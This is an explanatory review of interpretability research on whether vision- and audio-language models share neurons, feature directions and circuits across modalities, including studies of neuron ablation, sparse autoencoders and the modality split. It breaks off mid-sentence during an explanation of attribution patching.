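The evidence favours image information joining the text gradually rather than at a single layer. In the models that researchers tested by blocking or separating the modalities, the interaction that matters usually starts after the first few layers and continues over a broad range of layers. Skipping caused the greatest loss about 25% of the way through LLaVA-1.5, 38% through InternVL2 and 44% through LLaVA-OneVision. In the two encoder-free models, delaying the interaction past the first 25 to 29% of the network did harm. No study has found one layer that every model needs for joining images and text.

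Within that band, information from the picture can reach the last position directly or pass through other text positions first. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested both routes using attention knockout on a Qwen3-VL model with 4 billion parameters. When the model had to recognise simple shapes, blocking either route left its accuracy at 100%, compared with 24.5% without the picture. For questions about how objects relate to each other, blocking the flow from the picture to the other text positions lowered accuracy by 27 to 41 percentage points in four of five tests. Blocking the direct route lowered it by at most 10 points.

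Recognising a simple shape is closer to naming a dog than answering a question about spatial relations is, and it still worked when either route was blocked. This degeneracy in the routes is evidence against a hub at any one set of text positions. A hub made of components in the middle layers is still possible, because a transformer applies the same neurons at every position and both routes could use them. Blocking attention also doesn't show how the model represents the information it receives. A text position that has received information from a picture of a dog might use the same neurons as for the word "dog", or entirely different ones.

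## Do single neurons respond to a concept in more than one modality?

Some neurons in the human brain, called concept cells, respond to many different representations of the same person. Rodrigo Quian Quiroga and his colleagues reported such cells in 2005, in epilepsy patients with electrodes in their brains. Bau Lab's *Neuron Interpretation* describes one that fired for pictures of the actor Halle Berry as Catwoman, drawings of her and her written name, but not for other famous actors. If multimodal models have anything similar, one neuron might respond to a photograph of a dog, a bark and the word "dog".

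### Spider-Man in CLIP

In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) found neurons in CLIP's image encoder that respond to the same concept in pictures and in printed words. To learn what a neuron responds to, they looked at the pictures that activated it most, the words that activated it most when printed as images, and artificial pictures optimised to activate it. One neuron responded to spiders, to the printed word "spider", and to Spider-Man, both in costume and in drawings.

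However, all of these inputs were pictures, and the image encoder processed the printed words as part of the image. Typed text goes through CLIP's separate text encoder, so it never reaches the Spider-Man neuron. A single neuron can therefore respond to a concept in very different pictures, but this one does not respond to it in two modalities.

Dedicated neurons are also rare. Goh and colleagues note that CLIP represents the vast majority of the people it recognises by a combination of neurons. Even the neuron for Donald Trump, which they found in every version of CLIP they studied, responds weakly to his colleague Mike Pence and helps to represent Pence. OpenAI's announcement of the discovery, *Multimodal neurons*, adds that CLIP can often recognise photographs of San Francisco, but the researchers found no neuron for the city. They suspect the model represents it as a direction in its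 activations or in some more complex way.

Goh and colleagues ran a small causal test. For each of a set of emotion words, they identified the image neuron that contributed most to it, raised that neuron's activation while the encoder processed a blank image, and confirmed that the encoder's output then matched the word better.

### Neurons that turn pictures into words

Schwettmann, Chowdhury and colleagues (2023), in *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers*, studied a model that combined an image encoder trained only on pictures with GPT-J, a language model trained only on text. Training the combined model adjusted only the linear connector between them.

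The researchers looked for the neurons that contributed most to a noun in the model's caption, such as "horse". If z<sub>n</sub> is neuron n's value before the layer applies its non-linear function, and y is the model's score for the noun, they ranked neurons by

g<sub>n</sub> = z<sub>n</sub> · ∂y/∂z<sub>n</sub>

This roughly estimates how much the score would fall if z<sub>n</sub> were zero. They then converted the vector that each top neuron adds to the residual stream into the words it makes more likely. For example, one neuron in layer 12 responds most to water in pictures and makes words such as "swim" and "fishes" more likely.

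Switching off the 6,400 highest-ranked neurons, about 1.4% of the total, cut the noun's probability by 80% on average, while switching off the same number of random neurons from the same layers hardly changed it. GPT-J was trained only on text, so its neurons must have learned to promote these words from text, and the connector activates those neurons.

Schwettmann and colleagues call such neurons multimodal because they respond to pictures and promote words in the model's output. This is a weaker property than responding to a concept in both modalities, since a neuron can promote the word "horse" without responding to that word in the input.

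Pan, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *Finding and Editing Multi-Modal Neurons in Pre-Trained Transformer*, used a simpler score for LLaVA and InstructBLIP, another model with an image encoder and a language model. If a<sub>n</sub> is the neuron's activation at the last position, v<sub>n</sub> is the vector it adds and o<sub>t</sub> is the output vector for token t, the score is

s<sub>n,t</sub> = a<sub>n</sub>(v<sub>n</sub> · o<sub>t</sub>)

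In LLaVA, the top neuron for a picture of a church promoted the words "church", "churches" and the German "Kirche". When five pictures showed the same thing, over 20% of the top 100 neurons were common to all five.

To test whether the neurons affected captions, the researchers added random noise to the output vectors of the top five neurons for a noun. In one example, noise in the neurons for "sky" removed the sky from the caption, while noise in those for "tree" turned the caption into gibberish. Noise in five random neurons had no effect. The researchers also edited the neurons for "bird" to promote "cat" instead. LLaVA then described a bird in a different photograph as a cat, but its caption for a river landscape stayed the same.

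These edits seem to have changed the word more than the concept. After a similar edit, InstructBLIP described a cat in a tree as "a white clock sleeping in a tree". If the edit had replaced the concept of a cat with that of a clock, the model would probably not have kept "sleeping". The selection method makes this outcome more likely because it selects neurons that directly promote a particular word.

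### How many neurons respond to both images and text?

In *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models*, Xu, Lan and colleagues (2025) sorted every feed-forward neuron in LLaVA-1.5 and InternVL 2.5 by the kind of token it responds to. They gave each model 23,000 pictures with detailed descriptions and, for each neuron, took the 50 examples that activated it most. An example counted as visual if the neuron responded strongly to more than four image tokens, as textual if it responded strongly to more than two text tokens, and as multimodal if both were true. The table shows the share of neurons for which over 80% of the examples were of one type.

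| Type of neuron | LLaVA-1.5 (352,256 neurons) | InternVL 2.5 (458,752 neurons) |
|---|---|---|
| Visual | 5.4% | 8.6% |
| Text | 14.2% | 5.6% |
| Multimodal | 5.5% | 3.5% |
| Weak response to both | 5.7% | 12.8% |
| No clear type | 69.2% | 69.5% |

Neurons that are clearly multimodal are a small minority, but LLaVA-1.5 has about 19,000 of them. Most neurons fall between the types, so the proportions depend heavily on the thresholds used to classify them.

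A multimodal neuron in this census does not necessarily represent one concept. Xu and colleagues found some that responded to aeroplanes and airports in both pictures and text, but also one that responded to doughnuts and carrots. When they asked GPT-4o to describe what multimodal neurons respond to, the activations predicted from its descriptions had an average correlation of only 0.235 with the real ones.

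The set-up may also make neurons look more multimodal than they are. Each picture and its description were in the same input, so attention could carry information from the picture to the text positions. A neuron that was active at the word "doughnuts" may have been responding to the doughnuts in the picture. Researchers have to present the two modalities separately to rule this out.

### Sound and text in separate runs

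*Uncovering Audio-Text Alignment in Large Audio-Language Models through Cross-Modal Concept Neurons* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) did this with sound in three models: Qwen2.5-Omni, Audio Flamingo 3 and DeSTA2.5-Audio. Each model received a recording with a question about it in one run, and only a sentence such as "The sound in the audio is from a dog" in another. The recordings covered nine animals, five emotions, eight spoken languages and two genders, or 24 labels per model.

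Many neurons are highly active whatever the input, so the researchers looked for neurons that are more active for one label than for the others. Let μ<sup>m</sup>(c) be a neuron's average activation for label c in modality m, which is either audio or text. The neuron's distinctiveness is

s<sup>m</sup>(c) = μ<sup>m</sup>(c) − (average of μ<sup>m</sup> over the other labels)

For each label, they listed the k most distinctive neurons for audio and the k most distinctive for text, where k was 100 or 200. They measured the overlap between the two lists with the Jaccard index, which is the number of neurons on both lists divided by the number on at least one. If x neurons are on both lists, then

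J = x / (2k − x), so x = 2kJ / (1 + J)

If each list has 100 neurons, an index of 0.1 means that about 18 are on both lists. The other 82 or so on each list are distinctive in only one modality.

Across the three models and four attributes, the average index ranged from 0.094 to 0.264, so the lists shared roughly 17 to 42% of their neurons. In Qwen2.5-Omni, two random lists of 100 neurons would share 0.02 neurons on average. The overlap is therefore far above chance, although most of the top neurons are not shared.

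Some of the overlap also occurs between different labels. For animals in Qwen2.5-Omni, where k was 200, the audio and text lists for the same animal had about 79 neurons in common. The lists for two different animals, such as the sound of a dog and the word "cat", had about 34 in common. Matching pairs shared significantly more neurons than mismatched pairs in all nine testable cases. The researchers could not test gender this way because its two labels allow too few mismatched pairs.

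### What does cosine similarity miss?

Lin and colleagues use these results to criticise the evidence for the semantic hub hypothesis. Wu and colleagues had compared whole vectors, but most of the numbers in a vector may have nothing to do with the label. To show how much this matters, Lin and colleagues compared every audio label with every text label and split the variation in similarity into parts:

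M<sub>ij</sub> = α<sub>i</sub> + β<sub>j</sub> + δ[i = j] + ε<sub>ij</sub>

M<sub>ij</sub> is the similarity of audio label i and text label j. The terms α<sub>i</sub> and β<sub>j</sub> allow for labels that are similar to everything, δ is the extra similarity of matching labels, and ε<sub>ij</sub> is the remainder. The table shows the share of the variance due to δ, first for cosine similarity and then for the overlap between lists of neurons.

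| Attribute | Qwen2.5-Omni: cosine | Qwen2.5-Omni: neurons | DeSTA2.5-Audio: cosine | DeSTA2.5-Audio: neurons | Audio Flamingo 3: cosine | Audio Flamingo 3: neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal | 8.7% | 70.1% | 0.1% | 9.2% | 9.7% | 67.1% |
| Emotion | 0.9% | 25.0% | 1.6% | 52.0% | 1.1% | 45.5% |
| Gender | 0.2% | 76.0% | 1.9% | 91.7% | <0.1% | 68.6% |
| Language | 0.2% | 55.1% | 0.1% | 9.7% | 0.4% | 59.3% |

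Neuron overlap reveals the match between sound and text much more clearly than the cosine similarity of whole vectors in every case. But the researchers subtracted the average of the other labels before choosing neurons, but not before computing cosine similarity. Whole vectors might also reveal the match after the same subtraction, so the table does not show that the shared information lies in a few neurons.

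The critique also does not refute Wu and colleagues' main finding, because Wu's team examined each layer separately, whereas Lin and colleagues combined the feed-forward activations of all layers into one vector. A difference between matching and mismatched pairs can also be consistent even if it accounts for little of the overall variance.

### Steering what a model hears

Neurons can be active for both a sound and its description without affecting the model's answer. To test for such an effect, Lin and colleagues computed how each neuron's activation differed between the text descriptions of two labels, such as "happy" and "sad". They then added a multiple of this difference to the neurons on both lists for "happy" while the model processed a sad voice. Because the change came only from text, more "happy" answers would mean that the model can use the text pattern when it interprets sound.

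For 42 of the 72 combinations of model and label, steering the shared neurons produced the new answer significantly more often than steering five random sets of the same size. These were 18 of 24 labels in Qwen2.5-Omni, 17 in Audio Flamingo 3 and 7 in DeSTA2.5-Audio. Steering worked most often for emotions (13 of 15) and less often for animals (12 of 27). In the strongest case, it made Qwen2.5-Omni answer "happy" for every silent recording, compared with 20% of them without steering and 45% with the best random set.

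Random neurons are a weak baseline, though. The shared neurons are on the text list because their activation differs strongly between text labels, so the same steering formula probably changes their activation much more than that of random neurons. Steering the neurons that are distinctive only for text would have better tested whether the shared ones are special.

In a further test on emotions in Qwen2.5-Omni, the shared neurons still did better than random neurons from the same layers, so their location does not explain the effect. Changing activations only at the audio positions reduced their advantage to 54–82% of its original size.

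### Switching the shared neurons off

In the last experiment, Lin and colleagues switched off increasing numbers of the shared neurons for all labels of one attribute and recorded how many it took for accuracy to fall by more than 10% and stay down. In Qwen2.5-Omni, this required between 1,255 and 3,817 neurons, or 0.24 to 0.72% of the total. Accuracy on the other three attributes did not fall this way until at least 36,000 neurons were off. The damage was selective in ten of the twelve combinations of model and attribute, but for gender in Audio Flamingo 3, this selectivity appeared in only 39% of repeated samples of the test questions.

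The neurons seem to represent meanings rather than particular words. Replacing "angry" with "furious" and the other emotion words with synonyms identified largely the same neurons in Qwen2.5-Omni, and switching these off did similar damage.

The neurons that rank highest in both modalities matter, but the model also depends on neurons that are distinctive in only one. For the nine animals in Qwen2.5-Omni, the lists of 200 contain at most about 710 shared neurons in total. Accuracy dropped lastingly only when the researchers used longer lists and switched off 1,745. Switching off the same number of neurons chosen only for their response to audio was about as harmful, and many of these were not on the text lists.

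Some of the damage may not concern sound, because the researchers switched the neurons off at every position, including those of the multiple-choice question and its answer options. When they switched neurons off only at the audio positions, impairing emotion recognition took 12,804 neurons instead of 1,618. Damage to a hub should also impair the model's handling of written descriptions, but all four tasks used recordings, so the experiment does not show whether switching off these neurons would do that.

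DeSTA2.5-Audio gave weaker results, with no selective damage for animals or languages. The result for languages may be because the model also receives a transcript of any speech it detects, written in the language of the recording, so it can identify the language without using the audio. Transcripts cannot explain the result for animals, because 94% of the animal recordings had an empty transcript and only about 1% of the transcripts named the right animal. DeSTA2.5-Audio's language model was also kept frozen, whereas the language models in the other two were trained on audio. This training may help to create shared neurons, but DeSTA2.5-Audio is also built on a different language model, and three models are too few to tell which difference matters.

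### Voices, faces and facts

Sounds and pictures can also activate some of the same neurons. In *Emotion Across Speech and Faces*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2026) looked for neurons that were active more often for one emotion than for any other, testing voice recordings and photographs of faces separately. They selected the top 0.5% of neurons for each emotion, or about 2,650 in Qwen2.5-Omni. The voice and face sets had few neurons in common, but they shared more when the emotions matched.

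Switching off the neurons found using faces that show a given emotion reduced Gemma-4 12B's recognition of that emotion in faces from 60.5% to 34.7% on average, while recognition of other emotions rose slightly. In the three models tested, neurons found using voices also affected recognition of the same emotion in faces, and vice versa. However, both tasks required the model to choose from the same list of emotion words. Neurons that help the model match its judgement to the word "anger" would affect both tasks even if the model had processed voices and faces separately up to that point.

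For facts about people and things, the top-ranked neurons for text and for pictures can be almost entirely different. In *Correct When Paired, Wrong When Split*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked InstructBLIP for the same fact by naming the subject in text and by showing a picture and asking about "the person in the image". They ranked the neurons for each version using Pan and colleagues' score. The overlap was 0.018 for the top 50 neurons, or one or two shared neurons, and 0.022 for the top 1,000. When they changed a fact using questions with pictures, the model often still gave the old answer to text-only questions.

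This is direct evidence against a single store for such facts, but part of the separation may come from simply having a picture in the input. When Fu and colleagues showed the picture and also named the subject, the top neurons were almost the same as with the picture alone (an overlap of about 0.93). The model may use different neurons whenever its input contains a picture, even when the name identifies the subject. Naming the subject next to an unrelated picture would test this.

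### Are these neurons where the modalities meet?

Most studies find shared neurons mainly in later layers. In the census, multimodal neurons were most common in the high layers, while visual and text neurons were more common in the early and middle layers. In Qwen2.5-Omni, between 48% and 73% of the shared neurons for each emotion were in the last quarter of the network. The exception is the study by Schwettmann and colleagues, which found most of its top neurons in layers 5 to 10 of 28.

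The choice of score explains some of this difference. Pan and colleagues measured only a neuron's direct effect on the output, so an early neuron that works by influencing later layers scores low. The gradient that Schwettmann and colleagues used includes indirect effects. When Pan and colleagues applied both methods to LLaVA's caption for the picture of a church, the top three neurons by their score were in layers 31, 34 and 39, and the top three by the gradient were in layers 9, 20 and 24. But this bias cannot explain why the neurons in Lin and colleagues' study and in the census were also mostly in late layers, because those neurons were selected by their activation.

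In the attention-blocking experiments, by contrast, images had their main effect on the text well before the last quarter of the network. Many shared neurons are therefore probably active after the model has begun to combine the modalities, and may help it turn a concept into an answer. A neuron that responds to both a bark and the word "dog" may only be receiving a concept that earlier layers put together, though it could still belong to a hub that spans many layers.

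## Does a concept have the same direction for images as for text?

One neuron is often active for several concepts, like the one in LLaVA-1.5 that was active for doughnuts and carrots, and one concept is often spread across many neurons. Counting shared neurons can therefore miss a shared concept or suggest one where there is none.

Many researchers look for feature directions and ask whether "dog" has the same direction for photographs as for text. If it does, the two modalities share a code for "dog", regardless of where that code is or how many neurons it uses.

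### How a sparse autoencoder works

The usual tool for finding directions is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that researchers train on the vectors of a finished model. It rewrites each vector as a sum of a few directions, each meant to stand for one concept. Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, describe the basic version. An encoder turns the vector x into a list of activations z, one for each unit of the SAE:

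z = ReLU(W<sub>enc</sub> x + b<sub>enc</sub>)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0. A decoder then tries to rebuild x from the activations:

x̂ = b<sub>dec</sub> + Σ<sub>i</sub> z<sub>i</sub> d<sub>i</sub>

Here d<sub>i</sub> is the direction that belongs to unit i. Training adjusts the directions, the encoder's weights and the two bias vectors b to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ<sub>i</sub> |z<sub>i</sub>|

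The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second penalises activity, so most units stay at 0 for any given input. Many newer SAEs drop the second term and keep only the k largest activations. An SAE usually has many more units than x has numbers, which gives it room for thousands of directions. Researchers don't specify the concepts in advance, so they have to work out what each unit stands for from the inputs that activate it most.

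### The modality gap and the modality split

In CLIP and similar models, image and text vectors occupy separate regions of the joint space, a separation called the modality gap. The vector for a photograph of a dog is typically more similar to the vectors of other photographs, whatever they show, than to those of captions. CLIP can still match pictures with captions because the right caption only has to be closer to the photograph than other captions are.

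Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces*, trained SAEs on image and text vectors from CLIP and three other models. For each unit, they calculated how much of its activity came from images:

score<sub>i</sub> = (average z<sub>i</sub> for images) / (average z<sub>i</sub> for images + average z<sub>i</sub> for text)

A unit scores 1 if it is active only for images and 0 if it is active only for text. In all four models, most units scored near 0 or 1, especially the most active ones. A concept such as "dog" therefore tends to activate one SAE unit when it appears in a picture and another when it appears in text. Later researchers named this the modality split.

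Random variation between SAEs does not fully explain the split. Papadimitriou and colleagues trained five SAEs with 4,096 units each on the same SigLIP 2 vectors. Matched units from different SAEs had an average similarity of 0.16, but the average was 0.92 for the 512 most active units, which accounted for about 99% of all activity. The unstable units represented rare things, such as yaks.

However, a unit that is active for only one modality can still have a direction that carries information about both. Papadimitriou and colleagues used each direction to guess whether a vector came from an image or from text. Many directions, especially in CLIP and AIMv2, predicted the modality little better than chance, even though their units were active almost exclusively for one modality. This can happen because the SAE keeps only the k largest scores. Suppose a unit needs a score of 1 to be kept, and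 photographs of dogs score 1.1 on average while the word "dog" scores 0.9. The unit will respond mostly to photographs, although its direction represents "dog" almost equally well for both.

They also looked for pairs of units that connect the modalities. Their bridge score is high when an image unit i and a text unit j are active for matching pictures and captions, and when their directions are similar:

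B<sub>ij</sub> = (average of z<sub>i</sub> for the image × z<sub>j</sub> for its caption) × (d<sub>i</sub> · d<sub>j</sub>)

An image unit for surfboards, for example, had high scores with a whole group of text units for related descriptions.

### Separate SAEs for images and text

If the split came only from the selection step, corresponding image and text units should have nearly the same direction. Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Concept, Different Directions*, tested this in CLIP, MetaCLIP, OpenCLIP and SigLIP 2. They assume that a picture and its caption contain the same concepts with the same strengths z<sub>i</sub>, but that each concept may have one direction φ<sub>i</sub> for images and another, ψ<sub>i</sub>, for text:

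x = Σ<sub>i</sub> z<sub>i</sub> φ<sub>i</sub> for the picture, and y = Σ<sub>i</sub> z<sub>i</sub> ψ<sub>i</sub> for the caption

For each model, they trained one SAE on image vectors and another on text vectors. Each SAE had 8,192 units, of which eight could be active at a time. They then ran pictures and their captions from the COCO dataset through the two SAEs and correlated the activity of every image unit with that of every text unit. A high correlation suggests that two units stand for the same concept. They also measured the cosine distance (1 minus the cosine similarity) between the units' directions.

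Units with higher correlations had more similar directions, but the directions were rarely the same. Even for pairs with a correlation of at least 0.8, the typical distance was well above zero. Larger versions of the four models gave similar results.

One pair of units in CLIP responded to baseball, with a correlation of 0.67 and a cosine distance of 0.42 (a cosine similarity of 0.58), so their directions are about 55 degrees apart. For "policeman" the distance was 0.50, or 60 degrees. Random directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions are almost always close to 90 degrees apart, so the two baseball directions are clearly related.

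A concept's image direction and text direction can each be split into a shared part and a part that differs between them. If ρ is the cosine similarity between the two directions, the shared part makes up (1 + ρ)/2 of each direction's squared length, and the differing part makes up (1 − ρ)/2. For baseball, the shared part is 79% and the differing part is 21%.

The modality gap alone probably does not explain the 21%, because each SAE has its own bias vector, which can absorb a constant offset between images and text. Part of the 21% may come from the method, though. With a correlation of 0.67, the two units may represent slightly different things. For instance, the image unit might also respond to the grass of the field. Two SAEs trained on the same vectors can also represent rare concepts differently, so the distance between matched units from two image SAEs would be a useful baseline.

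Lee and colleagues suggest that the differences arise because CLIP-like training mainly rewards similarity between a picture and its caption. Frequent concepts contribute more to that similarity, so training pushes their image and text directions together more strongly, while the two directions for a rare concept may remain further apart.

### How the size of an SAE affects the result

Lee and colleagues also proved that an SAE trained on both modalities can split or merge a concept depending on how many units the SAE has. Suppose there are n concepts, each with one image direction and one text direction. With at least 2n units, the SAE reconstructs its inputs best by giving each of the 2n directions its own unit. "Baseball" then has two units, one for images and one for text, and a researcher finds a modality split.

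With fewer than 2n units, some directions have to share a unit. If all concepts are equally strong, the SAE tends to merge directions that are close together, whatever they mean. It might merge the image and text directions for baseball, which would look like a shared concept. But if the image direction for baseball is closer to the image direction for softball, it might merge those two instead. The proof covers a simplified SAE with one active unit at a time, and inputs that rarely contain more than one concept.

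In simulations with known concepts, a shared SAE merged image and text directions that were close but not identical. It reconstructed these directions less accurately than two separate SAEs with the same total number of units, but did better than they did when the directions were identical. Finding a unit that responds to both images and text is therefore not enough to show that the model uses one direction for both.

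### How the training loss affects the result

Researchers can also change an SAE's loss to encourage shared units. In *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings*, Dhimoïla, Fel and colleagues (2026) assume that a truly shared concept should have the same average squared activation for images as for text. They add a small term to the loss that is lower when a picture and its caption activate the same units.

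For a single concept, Lee and colleagues worked out when such a term makes the SAE merge the two directions. If λ is the weight of the term, merging gives the lower loss once

λ > 2(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ)

For baseball this threshold is about 0.53. For the same model vectors, the SAE uses two units below the threshold and one unit above it. The single unit points halfway between the two directions and loses the 21% in which they differ.

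Dhimoïla and colleagues had found earlier, however, that an SAE without such a term can miss concepts that really are shared. In artificial data where shared concepts had identical directions for both modalities, their ordinary SAE recovered when each concept was active with an accuracy of 0.29, compared with 0.52 for the version with the extra term. When the directions differed, both scored about 0.82, so the term did not seem to produce false shared concepts. The first result is hard to reconcile with Lee and colleagues' simulations, in which an ordinary shared SAE did well when directions were identical, possibly because the two groups used different kinds of SAE.

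In six CLIP-like models, Dhimoïla and colleagues found that units active for both modalities accounted for all of the match between images and text, while units active for only one accounted for the modality gap. Removing the single-modality units closed the gap without harming performance. This is good evidence that a shared set of directions is enough to match pictures with captions. But it doesn't rule out separate image and text directions for each concept, because a merged unit for baseball would still capture 79% of both.

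Lee and colleagues compared the approaches by using SAE activations from CLIP to find the right caption for each picture.

| SAE | Right caption ranked first | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|
| One SAE for both modalities | 6.1% | 0.090 |
| One SAE with Dhimoïla and colleagues' extra term | 4.7% | 0.091 |
| One SAE with another alignment term | 7.1% | 0.105 |
| Two SAEs, units not matched | 0.0% | 0.089 |
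| Two SAEs, units matched by correlation | 16.0% | 0.089 |

Matching only renumbers the units, so that the image unit and the text unit for baseball have the same number. This raised the score from 0 to 16% without changing any direction. The comparison is not entirely fair to Dhimoïla and colleagues, because it added their alignment term to a different kind of SAE from the one they used. In a test of sorting photographs into 1,000 categories, the other alignment term did slightly better than matching (26.6% against 25.1%).

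### Shared units in generative models

CLIP's two encoders share no layers, so these results cannot show what happens in a backbone that processes both modalities. The best-known shared unit in a generative model comes from Anthropic's *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), which trained an SAE on a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet using only text. One unit responded to photographs of the Golden Gate Bridge as well as to mentions of it in several languages.

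If a concept's image and text directions were unrelated, a unit learned from text could hardly respond to photographs of that concept. But the directions need not be identical. If they were 55 degrees apart for the bridge, as they are for baseball, a photograph could still activate the text unit 58% as strongly as text would.

Olson and colleagues trained an SAE on a middle layer of LLaVA-1.5 to look for units shared by text and images. In one run, they asked the model questions such as "What is a clock?" without a picture. In another, they showed it a picture of a clock and asked for a description without naming the object. For nearly all the classes they examined, many of the most active 1% of units were the same in both runs.

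However, Olson and colleagues took the units for the picture from the model's written answer, not from the image positions, so both runs measured the model while it was producing text about a clock. The units would overlap even if the image positions used completely different directions. The researchers describe the result as qualitative.

In *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities*, Liao, Yang and Wei (2026) trained SAEs on vectors from both image and text positions in four layers of Qwen2.5-VL. They used AI models to summarise what each unit responded to in pictures and in text. They compared an ordinary SAE with a structured one, whose loss has extra terms for images only. These terms encourage each unit to respond to a single region of a picture and each region to activate few units.

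| Layer | Units active for both modalities: ordinary SAE | Units active for both modalities: structured SAE | Share of these with consistent meanings: ordinary SAE | Share of these with consistent meanings: structured SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77% | 72% | 29% | 34% |
| 10 | 77% | 48% | 33% | 37% |
| 15 | 68% | 40% | 32% | 35% |
| 20 | 66% | 55% | 31% | 32% |

Most units in the ordinary SAE were active for both images and text, unlike in Papadimitriou and colleagues' study, but only about a third of those units had consistent meanings. Changing the SAE's loss while keeping the same model cut the share of units active for both from 68% to 40% at layer 15. The structured SAE's units were more consistent, but fewer were active for both modalities, so the share of all units with one meaning across images and text fell at three of the four layers, including from about 22% to 14% at layer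 15.

Even within one SAE, the general concept "dog" can have a unit shared by images and text while particular breeds do not. In the structured SAE, one unit responds to pictures of dogs in many settings and to the words "dog" and "puppy", and another responds to dogs with their tongues out in both pictures and text. But a third unit responds to pugs in pictures and to the word "umpire" in text, and a fourth responds to descriptions of Pomeranians in text and to city skylines in pictures.

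### Can training make the directions match?

Kravets, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether SAEs trained only on text can also reconstruct image vectors. They built LLaVA-style models, training only the connector between a fixed image encoder and a fixed language model. The text SAEs reconstructed image vectors well only in the last layers of Gemma 2, and not in any layer of Llama 3.1 8B.

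This seems to conflict with Krojer and colleagues' finding that most image vectors resemble word vectors from the start. But those matches were mostly with word vectors from the middle layers, whereas Kravets and colleagues used SAEs from the same layer as the image vectors. An image vector can also resemble a word vector and still contain much that text directions cannot reconstruct.

Kravets and colleagues then trained new connectors with an extra loss that penalised image vectors the text SAEs reconstructed poorly. With these connectors, the image vectors fitted the text SAEs from the first layer in both Gemma and Llama. Scores on questions about pictures changed only slightly, falling for the smallest Gemma model and rising on most tests for Llama. A model can therefore perform about equally well whether or not its image vectors fit the directions it uses for text.

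The new connectors also made text directions more effective at changing how a model describes an image. In one example, adding the text direction for "dog" at the patches that showed a cat on a couch made the model describe a dog on a couch. With DINOv2 as the image encoder, such replacements worked for 87 of 100 pictures with the new connector and 3 of 100 with a connector trained without the extra loss.

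But with CLIP as the encoder, the extra loss did not help, and replacements worked for only 11 of 100 pictures. Kravets and colleagues attribute this to CLIP's poor localisation of objects. In the smallest Gemma model, the CLIP patch that most strongly activated the unit for an object lay within that object only 20% of the time, compared with 93% for DINOv2. Changing the patches that show the cat therefore may not change the vectors that represent it.

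### Regions instead of directions

SAEs assume that a concept has one direction throughout the whole space. Kachko, Lapid and colleagues (2026), in *Through the LENS*, instead divided the space into 8,192 local regions, each with its own centre and a few directions of its own. They describe a vector x in region k as

x = μ<sub>k</sub> + W<sub>k</sub> z<sub>k</sub> + noise

where μ<sub>k</sub> is the region's centre, the ten columns of W<sub>k</sub> are its local directions, and z<sub>k</sub> gives the position along them. They applied this method, called LENS, to similar numbers of image and text vectors from two models. They counted a region as mixed if neither modality made up 80% or more of its vectors.

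| Model | Early layer | Middle layer | Late layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 (layers 8, 16 and 29) | 0 mixed regions | 55 (0.7%) | 472 (5.8%) |
| Qwen3-VL (layers 9, 18 and 27) | 464 (5.7%) | 61 (0.7%) | 128 (1.6%) |

Kachko and colleagues show examples of mixed regions that are about recognisable concepts. One in LLaVA contains pictures and words about rocket launches, and one in Qwen3-VL is about polar bears. But in every layer they examined, at least 94% of the regions belonged mainly to one modality. As in the census of neurons, each picture and its caption were in the same input, so attention may explain some of the mixing.

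Counting mixed regions is a poor way to find the layer where the modalities are joined, because information from the picture can evidently reach the text while image and text vectors still lie in separate regions. In the layer-skipping experiments, LLaVA-1.5 depended most on processing the picture around layer 8, where LENS detected no mixed regions. This casts doubt on Kachko and colleagues' conclusion that LLaVA joins the modalities late.

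Separate regions may also correspond more closely than a comparison of whole vectors shows. Kachko and colleagues used pictures, printed names and typed names of 1,000 kinds of things, and looked for the best match between forms. In several tests in the middle layers, comparing whole vectors found the right match less than 1% of the time, while comparing positions within the regions found it more than 27% of the time.

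They also moved vectors in LLaVA's layer 8 towards the centre of a chosen region and gave the model's output a combined score from 0 to 2 for fluency and fit with that region's concept. Moving image vectors towards mainly text regions scored 1.24, almost as much as moving them towards image regions (1.31). The model can therefore use a text-like vector at an image position, as in Wu and colleagues' experiments with inserted words. But these scores come from the most effective of 15 strengths for each region. Some of these strengths replaced most of the original vector, so the scores do not show that LLaVA normally represents pictures this way.

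### Where could a model translate between directions?

If "baseball" has different directions for images and text, some part of the model has to treat the two directions as the same concept. In CLIP, this can happen in the final comparison between the image and text vectors. An image vector and a text vector that each contain only "baseball" have a similarity of 0.58 instead of 1, which is enough to pick the right caption if the other captions score lower.

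In a generative model, a single neuron could respond to both directions if its input weights pointed halfway between them. If the directions were 55 degrees apart, each would activate the neuron 89% as strongly as a perfect match would. Even if they were at right angles, each would reach 71%. If the neurons that do this for all concepts were in a few neighbouring layers, those layers could form a hub. But these neurons could also be scattered across the backbone, with different ones responding to the two directions for different tasks.

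Attention could also translate between the image and text directions. When a text position takes in information from an image position, the model multiplies the image vector by the matrix W<sub>V</sub>, which can turn the image direction for "baseball" into the text direction. This would fit the results for LLaVA, where information from the picture joins the text before the two kinds of vectors mix. Many attention heads in different layers could then do the translation, with no single place that all concepts pass through.

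SAEs and LENS describe the vectors that a model produces, and all of these mechanisms could produce the same vectors. To tell the mechanisms apart, researchers have to switch off particular neurons or attention heads and test whether the model can still connect the picture with the word.

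## Do image and text tasks depend on the same components?

Researchers can test which components a task depends on by searching for a circuit, a small set of components that is enough for most of the model's performance, or by switching components off and seeing which abilities the model loses. If a model had a hub made of particular neurons and attention heads, the circuits for the image and text versions of a task should share those components, and switching them off should make the model worse at both.

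### How attribution patching finds a circuit

Patching is the most direct way to find a circuit. Suppose researchers give a model a picture of two bananas and ask how many there are. They then replace one component's activation with the one it has for a picture of three bananas. If this makes the answer "3" more likely, the component matters. But patching takes a separate run for every component, and a large model has hundreds of thousands of neurons at each position.

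Attribution patching estimates all these effects at once. Let LD be the model's score for "2" minus its score for "3". If a component's activation is a for the original picture and a′ for the other one, the estimated effect of the replacement is

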